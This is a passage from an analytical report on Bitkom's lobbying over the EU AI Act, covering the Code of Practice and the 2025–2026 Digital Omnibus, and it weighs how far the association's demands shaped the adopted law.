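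Bitkom lost on its main demands. The law regulates models themselves, uses a tier based largely on scale, and requires the training summary that Bitkom wanted to delete. The law also requires a policy on opt-outs, which resembles Bitkom's alternative, but in addition to the summary rather than in place of it. The Spanish presidency of the Council had already proposed something similar in October, before Bitkom published its copyright paper.

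In other respects the result was closer to what Bitkom wanted. Most providers avoided Parliament's broad duty to assess risks to fundamental rights, open-source models got lighter rules, and providers can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Google, Microsoft, Aleph Alpha and several governments had pushed in the same direction, so none of these changes can be attributed to Bitkom.

Observers disagreed about who had won, because the duties were lighter than in Parliament's draft but went further than the three governments had proposed. Corporate Europe Observatory and its allies warned that general-purpose AI had largely escaped the rules. Philipp Hacker, a law professor who had signed the open letter, told a Science Media Center (2024) briefing in January that the governments' opposition had very probably failed, and he welcomed that.

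The developers were fairly content. Arthur Mensch of Mistral called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said the then-current version was fine. The German AI Association welcomed the deal on 10 December as a step towards legal certainty (*EU AI Act*, 2023).

Bitkom was much harsher. A day earlier, Rohleder had called the agreement a "political showcase success at the expense of the economy and society" (Bitkom 2023, English version). He complained that codes of practice would cover only a small part of the requirements, while the law itself fixed the rest. So Bitkom was not simply repeating the view of Germany's AI developers, though a lobby group also has a reason to sound dissatisfied while officials are still deciding how to apply a law.

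In February 2024, on the day the member states' representatives voted on the text, Bitkom again objected to "rigid and far-reaching requirements" for general-purpose AI models as unnecessary. Susanne Dehmel of its executive board said the Act would hardly provide more legal certainty and urged the German government to keep bureaucracy low when implementing it.

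## The Code of Practice and the simplification of the Act, 2025–2026

After the Act passed, lobbying shifted to how companies would have to apply it. In September 2024, thirteen experts began drafting the Code of Practice for the Commission. By June 2025, before the Code was ready, Bitkom was asking the EU to change the Act itself.

### The critics' study of the Code

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, sets out the critics' case. It draws on interviews with participants, some anonymous, and on confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted to member states.

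More than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest in taking part in drafting the Code of Practice, and the AI Office, the Commission unit in charge, approved nearly 400 organisations. Companies that develop general-purpose models could attend separate workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, made up nearly half of the reported guest list, which also included Mistral AI.

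The other 350 or so organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to the study's sources, never received the minutes. For the general meetings, they had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where other participants could vote for them. During the meetings they could not unmute themselves and could react only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. The 350 or so organisations also included European companies and small firms, so many businesses that only use AI models had the same limited access as the civil society groups.

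Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the researchers that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the criticism, telling Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels. His claim is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops, although there was a practical reason to consult the companies that would have to follow the Code.

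The study's best evidence concerns two changes between the second and third drafts:

- **Discrimination.** The second draft separated systemic risks, which providers must assess and reduce, from additional risks that they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for large-scale illegal discrimination to move to the weaker category. The third draft moved it there.
- **Copyright.** Google and Microsoft objected to a duty to check whether datasets bought or taken from others respected copyright. In the third draft, this became a duty to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

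In both cases a specific request came before a matching change. But the drafters were also under political pressure, since the US administration was attacking EU digital rules and the Commission had promised that the Code would add no burden. The study also predates the final Code, which came out in July 2025.

Corporate Europe Observatory reads the identical wording as proof that Google and Microsoft coordinated. Both companies may instead have copied a third text, such as an association's draft, but nothing connects such a text to Bitkom. The study does not name Bitkom, and the only business association it quotes is BusinessEurope, which called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

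### Bitkom's part in the Code

Bitkom's October 2024 entry in the Lobbyregister, *Konkretisierung des AI Acts auf EU-Ebene* (2024), lists the Code first among the parts of the Act that the association wants to make friendlier to innovation and to users, followed by the Commission's guidelines, the technical standards for high-risk systems and the rules for the financial sector. The entry has no position paper attached, so it shows that Bitkom raised the Code with politicians and officials in Berlin but not what it asked them for.

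Some of its wishes appear in Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification*, the association's main paper on changing the Act, from June 2025. On general-purpose models, Bitkom made four requests:

- A company that adapts someone else's model should count as a provider only if the change is substantial and produces a new general-purpose model.
- The EU should review the computing-power thresholds regularly, every six months in the case of the top tier.
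- In the long run, tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, should supplement or replace those thresholds.
- Companies that sign the Code should have extra time after 2 August 2025 to put it into practice.

The first request would help many German companies, since a firm that fine-tunes a model for its own industry could otherwise take on duties meant for Google or OpenAI. The extra time would help only the few companies that build models and sign the Code. The third request continued Bitkom's 2023 argument that a model's size does not measure its risk, but Bitkom no longer asked the EU to abolish the top tier.

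### Bitkom's case for simplification

The rest of the June paper deals mostly with high-risk AI systems. Bitkom wrote it for the simplification package the Commission had announced. According to Lobbyregister's *Anpassung des AI Acts* (2025), Bitkom sent a 19-page paper on the subject to the parliamentary groups and members of the Bundestag on 17 June 2025. The Bundestag has no vote on EU regulations, but its members can press the German government, which votes in the Council.

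Bitkom's main reason was that the technical standards were late. These standards translate the Act's general requirements into concrete steps, and authorities presume that a company following them complies with the law. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the committee drafting the standards did not expect to finish all of them before December 2026. Bitkom expected about 35 standards and said that companies often need more than a year to implement one.

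Bitkom also complained of legal uncertainty. Medical device manufacturers, for example, already have to follow detailed safety rules and did not know how the new AI standards would fit with them. Bitkom cited a 2024 survey that found 69 per cent of companies in Germany needed help dealing with the Act.

The argument about standards is strong, and Parliament and the Council later gave the same reason for delaying the rules. The survey figure is weaker support, because a company that needs help may want clearer guidance rather than a later deadline. Bitkom's *Digital Omnibus Position Paper*, from February 2026, reported that 93 per cent of affected German companies considered the effort of implementing the Act rather high or very high. But only 46 per cent of German companies called for reforms to the Act.

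The June paper lists Bitkom's working group on artificial intelligence as the responsible committee. Like the three papers from 2023, it contains no footnote recording a minority view.

### What the EU adopted

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. One part amends the AI Act, and another would change data protection and other digital laws. In February 2026 Bitkom welcomed the proposal but called it too cautious.

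Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. That was less than a week before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

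The table compares Bitkom's main demands with the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Bitkom's demand | Adopted law | Did Bitkom get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules by at least 24 months | 16 months for listed uses such as hiring; 12 months for AI in regulated products | Partly |
| Move the AI rules for all regulated products into the laws for each sector | Only machinery moves; the Commission must specify where other product makers can skip overlapping duties | Partly |
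| Delay the transparency duties, by 12 months according to the 2026 paper | Four months, only for marking AI-generated content and only for systems already on the market | Only a small part |
| Abolish registration in the EU database | Registration stays, with shorter entries for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Only a small part |
| Drop the compulsory template for monitoring products after sale | A voluntary template | Yes |
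| End authorities' access to source code | No change, and the AI Office can now request it too | No |
| Abolish the Commission's power to write substitute rules when standards are late | No change | No |
| Stop national authorities from demanding extra measures for systems that comply | No change | No |
| Drop the separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights | The assessment stays, but companies can reuse parts of their data protection assessment | Only a small part |
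| Revise the rules for general-purpose models | No change to the providers' duties or the thresholds | No |

Bitkom got a shorter delay than it wanted but more certainty about the dates. The Commission had proposed dates that depended on when the standards were ready, with final deadlines in case they took too long. Bitkom objected that companies could not plan around this and asked for fixed dates. The adopted law fixes the dates at the Commission's proposed final deadlines, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

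On transparency, the final result was further from Bitkom's position than the Commission's proposal had been. The Commission had proposed six extra months for marking AI-generated content. Bitkom asked for twelve and wanted the extension to cover new systems and the companies using them as well. Parliament and the Council cut the period to four months, ending on 2 December 2026.

Manufacturers also won some smaller concessions. Bitkom had complained that authorities might treat too many components as safety components, which can make a product high-risk, and might require outside testing where existing rules let manufacturers do their own. Under the new law, components that serve only convenience or efficiency do not count as safety components unless their failure would endanger people. The law also makes clear that a manufacturer need not hire an outside tester just because its product contains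 high-risk AI. Car makers remain covered by the Act, although Bitkom wanted them fully exempted from its high-risk requirements.

Bitkom opposed giving authorities access to source code, arguing that they could not protect it well enough and that leaks would expose security flaws or trade secrets. It also argued that requiring companies to grant access might conflict with the EU's trade agreement with Japan. Lawmakers kept the power to demand access and extended it to the AI Office.

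All this is weak evidence that Bitkom itself changed the law. Several requests from its June 2025 paper reappear in the Commission's later proposal. But the standards were visibly late, and the Commission had announced a simplification before Bitkom published its demands. Where Bitkom had few such arguments, as with source code, it got none of what it asked for.

### Who gains from the changes

The delay gives more time to a wide range of companies, including German manufacturers of medical devices, software firms that sell hiring tools, and employers that use them. Big Tech companies also benefit if they sell high-risk systems, but they are a small part of this group. Moving machinery into its own sector law mainly helps machine builders, a strong industry in Germany.

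People on whom companies use these systems, such as job applicants, have to wait longer for protection. Systems on the market before the new date generally do not have to meet the high-risk requirements until their makers change the design significantly, so the delay exempts more systems. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Bitkom did not get lighter duties for general-purpose models, which would have helped a much smaller group. It also failed to remove the Commission's right to inspect the source code of such models. Removing that right would mainly have benefited the companies that build them.

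Bitkom welcomed a change that made the AI Office solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those built into very large online platforms. This helps Google and Microsoft by letting them deal with one authority instead of many, but that authority can also inspect their offices and fine them.

The clearest conflict of interest among Bitkom's members is between suppliers and customers. If a small firm turns a larger company's AI system into a high-risk product, the amended Act specifies that the original provider must hand over adequate documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give the firm access for testing. It also adds fines for providers that refuse. A provider can avoid the duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

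Bitkom asked for none of this in its 2025 paper or in the AI chapter of its 2026 paper, although the change would help many smaller members. Its silence fits the charge that the association puts its largest members' interests first. But its members may also have disagreed, or Bitkom may have wanted the package only to remove duties.

### Data protection and the German government

The critics' strongest objections concern the other part of the Omnibus, which would change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compared the Commission's proposals with lobby papers from technology companies and their associations. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that the comparison found seven of the eight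 main changes close to industry positions.

One of these changes would let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" when developing AI with personal data. Under the GDPR, a company with such an interest can use data without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. The critics argue that this would mainly benefit companies such as Meta and Google, which collect huge amounts of personal data through their platforms.

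On this point the study quotes three associations, CCIA, DigitalEurope and DOT Europe, but not Bitkom. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited eight companies and associations to respond, but not Bitkom, according to its *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. Yet Bitkom took much the same position in its February 2026 paper, which supported legitimate interest as the central legal basis for AI development and opposed national exceptions or additional consent requirements.

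Bitkom's *Wirtschaft will Entlastung beim Datenschutz* (2026), a survey from September, found that nine in ten companies wanted a reform of the GDPR and that half said data protection hindered their use of AI. These results support Bitkom's general call for reform better than they support a rule that lets Meta train a model on its users' posts. A company that wants to run a chatbot on its customer files may have little to gain from that rule, because using AI is different from training it.

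The critics concede that insurers, not Big Tech, were probably decisive on one of the changes, the looser rules for automated decisions.

Their evidence on Germany is more specific. In August 2025 Google asked the German government to support limits on people's right to obtain their own data. The government later proposed limits on the same right in an influential paper on the GDPR, and the Commission included a restriction in the Omnibus. The wording differs, but the sequence suggests that Google could take its request to the government without going through an association.

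LobbyControl's October 2026 article *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) describes how member states, led by Cyprus, tried early that year to reverse the Commission's most controversial proposals. In March, a Meta lobbyist wrote to a Danish official to ask about this and request a conversation. After Ireland took over the Council presidency, the member states restored many of the proposals with the German government's support.

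Duffy also criticises Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. In a September 2025 speech, Wildberger praised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and promised to give AI the training data it needs while respecting authors' rights. In this account, too, the companies deal with governments directly. It documents Germany's support for weaker rules and Big Tech's efforts to obtain them, but does not establish that Bitkom connected the two.

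On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on their position. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, this position would open up personal data for AI training. In *KI*, the privacy organisation noyb had attacked an earlier Irish draft as "digital expropriation". At the end of November, a broad European alliance called on Parliament and the member states to reject the disputed parts, according to heise online's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026).

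Raposo (2026) criticises the AI part from the opposite direction in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the changes are more cosmetic than real because they mostly buy time. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, summarises Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the EU's wider simplification programme. Many of them found the process too slow and too complicated.
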